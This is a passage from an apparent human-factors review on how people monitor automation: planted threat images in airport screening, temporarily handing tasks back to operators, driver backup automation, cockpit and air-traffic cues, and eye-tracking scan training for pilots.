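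In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed four years of threat image projection records from one European airport. The records cover about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners, or around 1,650 images per screener. The system aimed to put a planted image in 2.9% of bags, about one in 34. That is still rare, so the planted images probably reduce the effect of rarity without removing it.

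Screeners detect most of the planted images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) report a detection rate of 88% at the airport they studied and cite rates of about 80% to 90% from earlier research. But screeners may partly be learning to detect planted images rather than real threats. An ethnographer who observed and interviewed screeners reported that they recognized some of the images because the images looked artificial. A screener who searches for signs of a fake could score well and still miss a real bomb.

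To find out how common such signs are, Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. By their ratings, 24% of the images had visible flaws, such as an item that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Overall, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% when the item was planted among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was planted in a bag.

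This could inflate the scores. If screeners caught all of the 34% of planted items that looked wrong, they would have to catch 54 of the other 66 in every hundred, or 82%, to reach 88% overall. They would then miss 18% of convincing threats instead of 12%. This rough estimate is close to the worst case if only the rated flaws give planted items away, and the system would still look useful. Designers could also reduce the problem by planting fewer items in trays.

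A better test is whether screeners who catch more planted images also catch more real weapons. Airports run covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through security. Buser and colleagues compared planted-image scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests on 474 screeners, and the scores predicted the results. Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2017 study they cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. The newer result makes it unlikely that high scores come mainly from skill at spotting fake images.

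Good screeners would do well on both planted images and covert tests even if the planted images had taught them nothing, so doing well on both does not show that the images improve detection. To measure the benefit, an airport would have to compare covert test results for screeners who work with planted images and screeners who work without them. The evidence for using planted images to keep people alert therefore comes mostly from laboratory research on rare targets, though records from the job support using them to measure performance.

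Planted failures could serve as a measure of monitoring elsewhere too, but it takes a lot of them to judge one person. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 plants per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the plants were hard enough for the average detection rate to stay below 90%. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is chance. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test k times as long as one with reliability r:

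r′ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The airport data followed this formula. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual. Raising the reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 requires k = 1.7, or about 170 plants, and raising it to 0.9 requires almost 390.

Airports can plant guns in those numbers because a planted gun harms nobody and takes only a few seconds to deal with. A planted fault in a flying aircraft could distract the crew from a real one, and crews who knew about the practice might hesitate over a real fault, wondering whether it was a test. It would also be hard to plant enough faults. A screener meets 100 planted items in about 3,400 bags, while a pilot who met one planted failure a month would need more than eight years to meet 100.

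## Does handing the task back for a while restore monitoring?

An airline can ask a flight crew to do part of the automation's job for ten minutes. The crew works with real readings, and the airline doesn't have to plant faults, which it can hardly do in a flying aircraft. This is a form of adaptive task allocation, which means moving a task between a person and a machine during work. Researchers often discuss it as a way to help an overloaded person, with the automation taking over when work piles up. To restore monitoring, the task moves from the machine to the person and later back.

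### The 1996 experiment

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested the idea over three 30-minute sessions. They used the same MATB tasks as the 1993 experiment and again automated only the engine gauges. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. Members of a second group did so only if their own monitoring had been poor up to then. A control group never took over the gauges.

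The same researchers and Brian Hilburn had already described an experiment of this design, with 18 non-pilots, in a US Navy report, *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993). In the first 40 minutes, all the groups detected about 35% of the automation's failures. In the ten minutes after the automation resumed, the two groups that could take over the gauges detected about 60%, and the control group about 30%. The difference shrank over the remaining half hour.

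The gain was large but temporary, and even at its best people missed about four failures in ten. In related experiments, people who monitored the gauges manually caught over 75% of malfunctions. Experienced pilots, who detected more failures to begin with, also improved after ten minutes of manual control. In another experiment, people took over the gauges twice, in the middle of the second and third sessions, and their detection rate stayed above its original level.

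The two ways of deciding who took over worked about equally well, but this is weak evidence about which is better, because the two groups received nearly the same treatment. The cutoff for poor monitoring was a detection rate of 57%, and the average rate was 35%, so most people must have fallen below the cutoff.

The researchers reported how many failures people detected but not where they looked. The manual period may have made people check the gauges more often or made them better at noticing a malfunction when they did check.

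A later attempt to repeat the result failed. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, tested 60 people on the original MATB and its successor, MATB-II, using both old tube monitors and flat screens. Four groups took back manual control of the gauges halfway through, and a fifth never did. This had no significant effect on detection, although detection differed significantly between the two versions of the software. Mustapha Mouloua, a coauthor, had worked on the original experiment, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation for the failure.

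The replication could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If its five groups were equal, each had 12 people, and a comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.2 standard deviations or larger. But the groups in the 1993 report were even smaller, about six people each, and experiments that small usually overstate the significant effects they find. The true gain is therefore probably well below the jump from 35% to 60%, though probably not zero, because the original laboratory found a gain in several experiments.

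### Why would it work?

Doing a task by hand may remind people how a gauge normally moves and what a malfunction looks like. That could matter in jobs where skills fade over months, but it is a less convincing explanation for the gain here. The malfunctions were easy to detect by hand, and much of the gain faded within half an hour, when people would hardly have forgotten what a malfunction looks like.

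Manual control may instead change how often people expect a malfunction. In a similar experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), the gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. The more reliable routine caught 14 of these and left two for the person, who would have to deal with all 16 after taking over the gauges. When the automation resumed, people might keep checking as often as they had during manual control, until a quiet period changed their expectations again. This would explain both why the gain faded and why a second manual period helped. But people learn from manual control only that engines malfunction often, whereas the students in the Berlin training experiments learned that the automation misses malfunctions.

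Relief from monotony would produce the same pattern. If that were the cause, ten minutes of rest or an unrelated task should work as well, but the experiment didn't test this. Boredom is also a doubtful explanation for people who were already busy with two manual tasks, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* traced complacency to competition for attention. The computer model in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces the recovery when control returns to the operator at intervals. It does so without simulating boredom, so boredom isn't necessary to explain the effect, though it may still contribute in people.

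Expectancy fits the results best, and eye tracking could test this explanation. If it is right, people should look at the gauges more often just after the manual period, then less often as the gain fades. If refreshed knowledge is the cause, they should look no more often than before but notice more of what they look at.

### What should trigger the switch?

A system that moves tasks around needs a rule for when to do it.

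| Trigger | When the task moves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | At times when people's monitoring usually declines | Ignores how this person is doing |
| Performance | When the person's results fall below a cutoff | Acts only after performance has dropped |
| Workload | When the job becomes busy or quiet | Workload is hard to measure during work |
| Physiology | When heart rate or brain activity crosses a cutoff | These signals also change for unrelated reasons |
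| Gaze | When the eyes stay away from the display or road too long | Does not show whether the person notices what they look at |
| Event | When something specified in advance happens | Designers must foresee the event |
| Personal choice | When the person asks | People may not realize that they are monitoring badly |

A performance trigger would also be hard to use outside the laboratory. The MATB routine missed several malfunctions an hour, which was enough to score each person's detection. Automation in service fails so rarely that an employer would have to plant failures to get a detection rate to compare with a cutoff.

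No trigger for handing the task back is clearly best. In an experiment described in Morrison's report, some people took back the gauges on a schedule, some when their detection was low, and some when it was low unless they refused. Early results showed no clear difference among the three. Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, found that adaptive allocation reduced errors overall. But when a heart-rate trigger changed only part of the task, people made about 114% more errors than under the other combinations of trigger and method, which did not differ significantly from one another.

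In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025 and found that adaptive automation improved safety and the handling of failures by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). At that effect size, the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 62% of people without it. The benefits were larger when the person's state triggered the change in automation than when their performance did, possibly because people experience a performance trigger as a reprimand. However, the analysis combined systems that relieve a busy person with systems that return work to an idle one, and it counted awareness of the situation along with detection of failures, so it gives only weak support for handing a task back to improve monitoring.

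Timing may matter more than the choice of signal. In *Adaptive Aiding and Adaptive Task Allocation Enhance Human-Machine Interaction*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn had 24 pilots fly a simulated one-hour flight in which tracking was harder during the first and last 20 minutes, as in takeoff and landing. Eight pilots took over the engine display for ten minutes in the quiet middle phase and had automatic help with altitude in the busy phases. Another eight had the reverse arrangement, so they took over the engine display when they were busy. The other eight had neither change.

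Pilots with the well-timed arrangement detected far more failures of the engine automation than the others, and they kept their advantage in the last phase. Part of that advantage must be due to the altitude help, which left them more attention for the engine display. No group took over the display without getting the help, so the experiment can't separate the effect of taking over from the effect of the help.

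The badly timed arrangement brought no significant improvement over making no change, even in the quiet phase, when the pilots had easy tracking, help with altitude and recent manual experience of the engine display. With eight people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. But the result suggests that taking over a task does little for later monitoring if the person is too busy to give it enough attention.

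### What handing the task back costs

While a person does the task, the automation may no longer be doing it, and this can outweigh better monitoring. Suppose a routine catches a share r of malfunctions. If it runs all the time, people catch 35% of those it misses. If they take over for one ten-minute period in every three, they catch 75% of malfunctions during that period and 60% of the routine's misses the rest of the time. The total share caught is then:

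- Automation always on: r + 0.35(1 − r)
- Task handed back a third of the time: ⅓ × 0.75 + ⅔ × [r + 0.60(1 − r)]

If the routine catches 14 of 16 malfunctions, 92% of malfunctions are caught in total without handing the task back, and 88% with it. Handing the task back therefore leaves more malfunctions uncaught, even though it improves people's monitoring of the automation. On these figures, it increases the total caught only if the routine catches less than about 78% of malfunctions, and automation that poor would hardly be worth having. Designers could avoid the loss by keeping the automation running in the background while the person does the task, so that it can respond to any malfunction the person misses.

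Switching very often also causes problems. In the same volume as the pilot study, Gerald Hadley and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine graduate students did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Overall tracking error was lowest with the 15-second cycle. But in the five seconds after the students got control back, their error was about 31% higher with the 15-second cycle than with the 60-second one. Morrison's report also describes an experiment in which performance got worse as the number of switches increased. The decline appeared slightly smaller when people chose when to switch.

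Returning to manual control is not harmful in itself. In their 1992 experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated ten-minute periods of manual and automatic control and found no lasting loss of performance after the return to manual control.

People can also lose track of who is in control. Johnson warns that if automation changes its role unexpectedly, a person may fail to take over because they think the automation will handle the problem. A system meant to prevent complacency could therefore create this false expectation. Johnson recommends that the display show the current mode and the reason for each change, and that people always be able to override the automation quickly.

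### Cars that switch control when the driver looks away

In a car, a camera that tracks the driver's eyes can trigger a switch in who steers, in either direction. In one design, the car steers until the driver looks away for too long, and then the driver must steer. In the other, called backup automation, the driver steers and the car takes over when they look away. Backup automation spares people from supervising a machine that almost never fails, but it gives up much of the convenience of partial automation.

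*Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) compared the two designs in a simulator. Thirty-one people drove under three conditions, for about six minutes each, at a fixed speed of 70 km/h. Six times per drive, they heard a beep and had to change a CD in a player beside them while looking at it. Control switched after they looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds and switched back after they looked at the screen for 4.5 seconds.

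| Median result | Driver always steers | Backup automation | Forced manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from lane center, whole drive | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Distance from lane center while the driver steered | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane center | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |

With forced manual driving, the car stayed closest to the center on average because the automation steered about three-quarters of the time. But the automation handed over the steering just as the driver was looking at the CD player, and the car swerved further than with backup automation. The equipment caused part of this swerving, because the steering wheel was disconnected while the automation steered. If the driver had let the wheel turn, the car's steering jumped when the driver regained control.

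Drivers kept their lane better and had a lower workload with backup automation, and 22 of the 31 preferred it. Eight preferred to steer the whole time, and one preferred forced manual driving. But neither backup automation nor forced manual driving made people watch the road more. Compared with when they steered the whole time, they looked away more during the CD task with backup automation, apparently because they trusted the car to take over, and slightly more with forced manual driving.

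This study was not a fair test of forced manual driving as a deterrent, because participants were told to change the CD and received a score for doing so. A driver on a real road could leave the CD alone to keep the automation on. The road in the study also had no other traffic or obstacles, so the study measured lane keeping but not whether drivers noticed hazards.

A second study from Delft University of Technology added hazards. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020), 91 students each drove a desktop simulator for under three minutes while doing a memory task on a laptop. Two groups supervised partial automation, one with hands off the wheel and the other with one hand on it. Four drove with versions of backup automation, and one had no automation. A fallen tree appeared after about a minute and a stalled motorcycle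 after about two. The automation did not recognize either obstacle and would drive into both.

People who supervised the automation counted as visually distracted for 75% of the drive, compared with 54% for people with backup automation and 53% for those with no automation. So drivers with backup automation watched the road about as much as drivers with no automation doing the same memory task. The supervisors did not respond to 16 of 52 hazards (31%), compared with 3 of 102 (3%) for drivers with backup automation.

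That comparison makes backup automation look much safer than the collision counts do. Drivers with backup automation hit the obstacle in 45 of 102 encounters, while drivers with no automation hit it in none of their 24. The 3% includes only collisions in which the experimenter saw that the driver wasn't trying to avoid the obstacle. In another five collisions, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the driver was aware of it. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 18 of the remaining collisions to software faults and 19 to drivers who tried to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back from the automation.

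In 33 of the 45 collisions, the driver was looking at the screen at impact. Many of these drivers had noticed and understood what was happening, but the automation kept them from acting. The study therefore doesn't show that backup automation is safer than supervised automation, though a better way to regain control might prevent many of these collisions.

The version drivers liked most also had the most collisions. In two groups, the automation took over whenever drivers looked away for too long. In the other two, it took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something, which cut its share of the driving from 56% to 17%. Among drivers who could see the automation's status, the more selective version raised satisfaction from 3.9 to 6.3 out of 10. But the two groups with the selective version hit the obstacle in 33 of 50 encounters, compared with 12 of 52 for the other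 two groups. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that the selective version did not reduce safety, but they base this on time spent off the road and drivers' own ratings. The software faults may account for some of the difference in collisions, and speed may too, because the less selective automation slowed the car more often.

A programming mistake also doubled the planned limit for looking away, from 1.5 to 3 seconds, so the exact figures would not apply to a real car. The researchers had hoped that hiding the automation's status would stop drivers from relying on it, but drivers were distracted for about the same share of the time whether or not they could see the status. Owners of such a car would presumably soon learn that it steered itself whenever they looked away.

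At the fallen tree, two of the 13 supervisors with one hand on the wheel failed to respond, compared with 10 of the 13 with their hands off, although both groups looked away about equally often. Holding the wheel may have made supervisors think of steering sooner, or made it clearer that they were allowed to steer. By the time of the motorcycle, the hands-off group had already learned much the same lesson from one failure, and two people in each group failed to respond.

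## Can a better display make failures easier to catch?

Training and handing back a task are meant to change the person who monitors, but a designer can change the display instead. An obvious candidate is the small label that names the automation's mode in an airliner. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to an article in AeroSafety World (2008). When the mode changes, a green box briefly surrounds the new label, but Boeing's research found that pilots still miss 30–40% of these changes.

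Designers have tried moving an indicator closer to where people already look and making changes in it more conspicuous. They have also tried signaling changes through peripheral vision, touch or hearing, so that people learn of a change without looking at the indicator.

### Moving the gauges to the center of the screen

In the early complacency experiments, the two manual tasks were in the middle of the screen and the automated gauges were off to one side. People may have missed malfunctions just because the gauges were out of the way. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* (1997) by putting the gauges in the center. Twelve people who were not pilots completed four 30-minute sessions. For six of them, the automated routine always caught 87.5% of malfunctions. For the other six, the rate alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%.

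Even with central gauges, people with the constant routine monitored poorly, while people with the variable one did not. Both groups used the same screen, so the position of the gauges can't explain the difference. The variable routine missed more than twice as many malfunctions on average (28% compared with 12.5%) and gave people more reason to check, so expectancy can explain it. Moving the gauges did not solve the problem, although the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit because everyone had central gauges.

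In the same year, Duley and colleagues superimposed the gauges on the tracking task, so that anyone following the target had the gauges in view. People still monitored the automation poorly. *The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* describes an experiment that moved an automated target display nearer to or farther from a similar monitoring display. The 11 pilots did not show the expected benefit from having the two displays close together, though a study that small could easily miss a modest benefit.

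Moving a display closer to where people are looking won't help much if they miss malfunctions that are right in front of them. They may be filtering out the gauges while they attend to the target, as people counting basketball passes in a video filter out a person in a gorilla suit. In SEEV terms, moving the display reduces the effort of looking at it, but effort doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

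Drivers on real roads show the same gap between looking and noticing. In *Measuring Driver Perception*, Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020) had 13 drivers make 91 left turns at busy intersections in Delft. After each turn, the drivers parked and picked out photographs of the road users they had just met. They had looked within two degrees of 73% of the road users who mattered for the turn but recognized only 36% of them. They also recognized 18% of the road users who were never within ten degrees of their gaze. The drivers' gaze did not predict which road users they would recognize, though some of their choices may have been guesses, and they may have forgotten people they had noticed.

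### Head-up displays

A head-up display projects flight information, such as speed and altitude, onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who can read it while facing the runway. Pilots do better on most tasks with the display, but they can become so absorbed in the symbols that they miss what is visible through the screen.

In 1980, Fischer, Haines and Price reported that pilots in their simulator were more likely to miss an unexpected obstruction on the runway if they had a head-up display. In the studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 36% of unexpected events outside the window with a head-up display and 27% without one. The true difference may be larger, because some of the studies without a head-up display used another type of display that also makes pilots miss outside events, which would have raised the 27%.

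The highway-in-the-sky display draws the planned route as a path or tunnel on the instrument panel. Pilots using it missed 55% of completely unexpected events outside the aircraft, compared with 33% for pilots without it. Much of the difference arose because the pilots using it were looking down at the tunnel.

Wickens and colleagues also extended SEEV to predict what people notice. In this version, a simulated eye moves around the cockpit about twice a second, and an event counts as missed if the eye doesn't reach it within 7.5 seconds. Across six conditions, the predicted miss rates correlated with the observed ones at 0.73. The predicted miss rate for surprising events outside was 52% for pilots who had to monitor a cockpit display of nearby traffic, and 83% if they were also dealing with an engine failure.

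A designer can use such a model to reject a bad layout before building it. But the model assumes that looking at something is enough to notice it, so it is poorly suited to head-up displays, where the pilot's eyes are already pointing at the runway. Wickens and colleagues did not include head-up displays when they tested the model.

None of the unexpected events in the pooled studies appeared on the head-up display itself, so the studies show what pilots miss behind the symbols but not whether they would catch an automation failure shown among them. Duley's result with superimposed gauges gives some reason to doubt that they would.

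### Making a change stand out

Air traffic controllers work with large screens, so an alert often appears far from where they are looking. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compared five alert designs while people carried out another supervisory task. Color was less effective than movement, even when the color was animated. People sometimes missed alerts, but never when a pulsating box or concentric circles marked the aircraft, or when the background changed in opacity. The circles and the changing background disrupted people's main task, so the pulsating box was the best compromise.

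Pilots may overlook the green box around a new mode label partly because it appears suddenly but doesn't move. But movement doesn't always make a cue noticeable. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes a follow-up experiment in which people detected far fewer visual cues against a moving background of similar color. Modern flight decks typically have such a background. Making every indicator pulse would also keep any single one from standing out.

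### Signals that people can notice without looking

Peripheral vision is good at detecting motion and changes in brightness. Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, used this to announce mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Some instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator with a more conspicuous version of the usual mode label, and others flew it with a strip of light along the bottom of both monitors. With either design, pilots detected more changes and responded faster than with the standard label, and they did no worse on their other visual tasks. According to Sarter, pilots using the new designs still missed a considerable number of changes.

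Touch cues worked better than visual cues alone. Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter published an experiment in 1999 in which 21 flight instructors flew a simulator in three groups. One group had only the standard visual cues, another felt a vibration on the wrist, and the third had both. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that pilots with only visual cues noticed 83% of the changes, while the two groups with vibration noticed nearly all of them. Pilots with the vibrating device usually responded about one second faster, and in one case they responded in about two seconds instead of five.

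The vibration helped most when pilots were busiest, which is when complacency does the most harm. But pilots sometimes missed it when they were using the arm it was applied to, for example to move the controls. Vibration may also work less well in cars than in cockpits, since the car itself vibrates and thick clothing dulls the signal.

Pilots can also learn from both kinds of cue which mode change has occurred. In the vision experiment, two colors marked two mode changes, and pilots confused them once in 576 presentations. In the touch experiment, vibrations on the inner and outer wrist marked the changes, and pilots made seven mistakes in 168. Knowing which of two changes has occurred is still much easier than knowing what the airplane will do next. Several pilots in the 747 study looked directly at the wrong mode label and did nothing, and a vibration might only have made them look sooner.

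In *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues* (Hameed, Ferris and colleagues, 2009), thirty engineering students checked sums on a screen while a cue occasionally signalled that a simulated water system needed attention. They detected 83.3% of the cues when the cue was a small exclamation mark on the screen, and 99.2% when it was flashing circles above the sums or vibrations on the fingers.

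The circles and vibrations also indicated which part of the system needed attention, how urgent the job was and how long it would take. Students read all three correctly 70.7% of the time and the urgency correctly 88.2% of the time. They were supposed to switch to every urgent job, and they did so 93.1% of the time when they had read the urgency correctly. If they read urgent cues as accurately as the others, they both understood the cue and acted on it in about 82% of urgent cases (0.882 × 0.931), even though they almost always noticed the cues.

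These detection rates would probably be lower in service, because the pilots knew they had to watch for mode changes and the students received a cue on half of their trials. Someone who feels the vibration for the first time in three months might take longer to work out what it means.

### Sounds that tell drivers where to steer

Drivers can hear a warning wherever they are looking, and the sound can seem to come from one side. Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025), in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, tested whether such directional warnings help drivers of partially automated cars. Forty-eight drivers used a simulator at the University of Leeds in which the car drove itself at 60 mph in the middle lane. The screens went gray for about four seconds. When the picture came back, the automation had switched off, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane three seconds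 ahead, and a truck occupied the lane on one side.

Drivers heard "Left" or "Right" in the matching ear, or "Look" in both ears. The directional word named the free lane in one drive and the lane with the truck in the other.

| | "Look" | Word names the free lane | Word names the truck's lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the driver first steered | 0.93 s | 0.51 s | 0.55 s |
| First steering movement was toward the free lane | 86% | 94% | 95% |

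The directional words saved four-tenths of a second, in which a car at 60 mph travels about 11 meters. Drivers given them also swerved less sharply.

The sound began between zero and 0.6 seconds before the picture returned, and a longer lead made drivers respond faster. Each extra 0.22 seconds of lead cut response time by more than a fifth for the directional words, but by only 6% for "Look". Arabian and colleagues suggest that vision dominates when a sight and a sound arrive together, so an earlier sound has more influence.

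A simpler explanation may be that drivers who had already heard "Left" when the picture returned and the clock started had a head start on the decision. Some may have steered mostly in response to the word and checked the road afterwards. That was safe in this experiment because the words were always correct. If a car's sensors missed the truck, a driver with the same habit could steer into it, making a commission error.

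It is also unclear whether directional sounds bring drivers' eyes to the right place. Arabian and colleagues measured steering, not gaze, though they cite research in which drivers looked more at a hazard after a directional take-over request. But in an earlier experiment by Joost de Winter and colleagues, drivers responded faster to directional sounds but looked mostly at obstacles and mirrors, whatever the sound. Drivers can evidently use the information in a sound without looking toward it.

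### A diagram that shows the answer

Some displays announce a problem and also work out part of the solution. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have developed a diagram that shows air traffic controllers whether two aircraft will come too close. It surrounds one aircraft with the range of speeds and directions it could fly and marks in red those that would bring it into conflict with the other. A line shows the first aircraft's current speed and direction. If the tip of the line lies in the red zone, the two aircraft are in conflict.

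*Augmented Visual Feedback* (Eisma, Borst and colleagues, 2020) tested the diagram on 24 engineering students, about half of whom could see it. All the students looked at still pictures of two aircraft, with ten seconds for each picture, and pressed a key if they saw a conflict.

| | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 79.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe pairs mistaken for conflicts | 17.5% | 14.6% |
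| Time taken to detect a conflict | 4.6 s | 2.5 s |
| Difficulty rating, out of 10 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Share of looking time on the aircraft that could carry the diagram | 29% | 57% |
| Share of looking time on the other aircraft | 25% | 13% |

Students with the diagram missed about a third as many conflicts and found the task much easier. But the diagram was always right, so they could have answered every question correctly just by reading it. The small drop in false alarms may have been due to chance.

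Many of the false alarms came from misreading the diagram. In six of the 18 safe pictures, the line crossed the red zone but its tip lay beyond it, which meant there was no conflict. These six pictures account for 21 of the roughly 29 false alarms from students with the diagram. The students looked at the right thing and noticed the red, but some misunderstood the rule. Better instructions might fix this, since Eisma and colleagues gave only brief ones.

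The diagram also drew people's eyes away from the aircraft positions they would have needed to check it against. Eisma and colleagues warn that people might miss a collision if the diagram were wrong. The gaze figures may exaggerate this danger, because each picture stayed on the screen for ten seconds and the students with the diagram often answered in two or three, so some of the looking came after they had decided. The students never saw a wrong diagram, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have caught the mistake. The Berlin experiments on diagnostic aids suggest that some would have missed it even if they had looked at the evidence.

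### Failures the machine cannot sense

Every cue in these experiments depended on a machine detecting that something had happened. An airplane's computer always registers its own mode changes, so it can always vibrate the pilot's wristband when one occurs. But the MATB routine could not flash a light for a malfunction it had missed. Likewise, the automation in the Delft driving simulator did not recognize the fallen tree, so it could not warn anyone about it. Somebody still has to find such failures by looking.

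Engineers can add a separate sensor to catch some of what the automation misses. But a sensor sensitive enough to miss very little will raise more false alarms, and these outnumber the real ones when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 hours, and the sensor catches nearly every failure but raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. Over 100,000 hours, the operator hears about 100 false alarms and one real one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* calls the result a cry-wolf effect, in which people start to ignore the alarm. It cites work by Robert Sorkin and David Woods showing that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low.

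One remedy is an alarm that indicates how likely a failure is. Sarter describes displays that classify a failure as possible, probable or certain, and says they are better than a plain alarm at helping busy people decide whether to interrupt their work. These displays make false alarms less disruptive, but they can't help with a failure that the sensor doesn't register.

A good cue could even make silent failures harder to catch, by teaching people to wait for it. In the Berlin experiment on missed alarms, students whose aid had reported every fault in training checked less while it was silent, and most of them missed the first unreported fault. If a machine can sense a share s of failures, people catch this share of the total:

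P(caught) = s × P(caught | cue) + (1 − s) × P(caught | no cue)

Suppose people catch 40% of all failures without any cues. Designers then add a cue, and people catch 95% of the failures it announces, but they come to rely on it and catch only 20% of the silent failures, which it doesn't announce. They now catch more failures overall only if the machine can sense at least 27% of them. Most designers would expect their machine to sense more than that. But people would still miss more of the silent failures than before, and if those are the most dangerous, safety could get worse even as the overall detection rate rises.

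A display can still make silent failures easier to find by showing more of the process and less of the machine's assessment of it. Pilots in the 1968 simulator study noticed a drifting autopilot more often than a dead one, probably because the drift moved the instruments. Showing the autopilot's small, constant corrections might make a dead autopilot noticeable too, because the corrections would stop. The pilot would have to know that the display should be moving and look long enough to see that it wasn't.

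## Can people be trained to scan as experts do?

When no sensor registers a failure, a person can find it only by looking in the right place. Scan training teaches people where to look and in what order, usually by showing them what an expert does. The idea dates back to at least 1983, when Jones, Coates and Kirby tested a tape based on eye tracking in a commercial flight training program (*The Effectiveness of an Oculometer Training Tape on Pilot and Copilot Trainees*). But research grew slowly, and in 2014 Potter, Blickensderfer and Boquet still called studies of programs that train pilots to monitor "nearly nonexistent" (*Training Monitoring Skills in Helicopter Pilots*).

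Scan training could have three separate effects. It may make the learner's scan more like an expert's, improve the learner's performance on the task, and help the learner catch more automation failures. Researchers have measured the first two much more often than the third.

### How an expert's scan becomes a lesson

Researchers divide the cockpit into areas of interest, such as the airspeed indicator and the windshield, and use an eye tracker to assign each fixation to one of them. They can then calculate dwell shares, the percentage of looking time that each area receives. *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* (Martinez-Marquez, Pingali and colleagues, 2021) notes that heatmaps, which use color to show where people looked most, omit the order of the looks. Dwell shares omit it too. To study the order, researchers count how often the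 eyes move from each area to every other area and identify short sequences that recur.

They can also summarize the order in one number, the transition entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict where the eyes will go next:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of looks that go to area i, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that the next look after area i goes to area j. Suppose two pilots have identical dwell shares, and each gives three instruments a third of their looks. One always cycles through the instruments in the same order, which gives an entropy of 0. The other always moves at random to one of the other two instruments, which gives an entropy of 1 bit.

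An instructor can't use entropy to tell which pilot is better, because a predictable scan may be either well organized or inflexible. In a master's thesis from HEC Montréal, *Modélisation du regard d’experts pilotes comme guide attentionnel pour l’entraînement de novices*, Cormier (2023) cites one experiment in which entropy rose when a cockpit instrument failed and another in which it fell when trained pilots faced a more complex task.

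To turn a recording into a lesson, researchers lay the expert's gaze over a video of the task, often as a moving dot or as a spotlight that leaves the rest of the picture dark. Many add a spoken commentary. Researchers call the result an eye movement modeling example. *Eye tracking in Educational Science* describes how one group makes them. The experts are also experienced teachers, and they learn the task before recording so that their words stay close to their eye movements. They then check the recording for missing details and terms that students won't know. The group sees no point in making novices act like experts, so it asks the experts to adapt their performance for teaching.

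### Trials with pilots

Lefrançois, Matton and Causse (2021), in *Improving Airline Pilots’ Visual Scanning and Manual Flight Performance*, recorded 20 airline pilots as they flew an approach by hand in a full-flight simulator. They then identified the scanning sequences that the most accurate pilots used most often. Three of the top four began at one instrument, went to the attitude indicator, which shows whether the nose is up or down and whether the wings are level, and returned to the first instrument. The fourth was a longer sequence that also included engine thrust.

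These four sequences made up 53% of all sequences among the most accurate pilots, 34% among the average ones and 20% among those who never stabilized their approach. Part of this gap exists because Lefrançois and colleagues chose sequences that were common among the most accurate pilots.

About ten months later, 14 of the pilots came back for training. Seven got feedback on their earlier flight, including a video of their own gaze. They also saw how their dwell shares compared with those of the most accurate pilots, and watched a video of one of those pilots' gaze. The other seven got general guidance on monitoring, including a video on standard scanning, and watched a similar cockpit video that didn't show gaze. When all 14 flew another approach, the pilots given gaze feedback flew better than the others, and their scans had become more like those of the most accurate pilots.

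This is encouraging, but each group had only seven pilots. The pilots with gaze feedback also saw graphs of how accurately they had flown, which the others did not. A pilot who learns that they landed too far down the runway may correct this without the gaze video.

The target for the dwell shares also has a weakness. For each of nine cockpit areas, Lefrançois and colleagues treated a pilot's share as efficient if it fell within two standard deviations of the most accurate pilots' average. If the nine shares varied independently and followed a normal distribution, about a third of equally good pilots would fall outside at least one range. An instructor who relied on these ranges would correct many pilots who were already scanning well.

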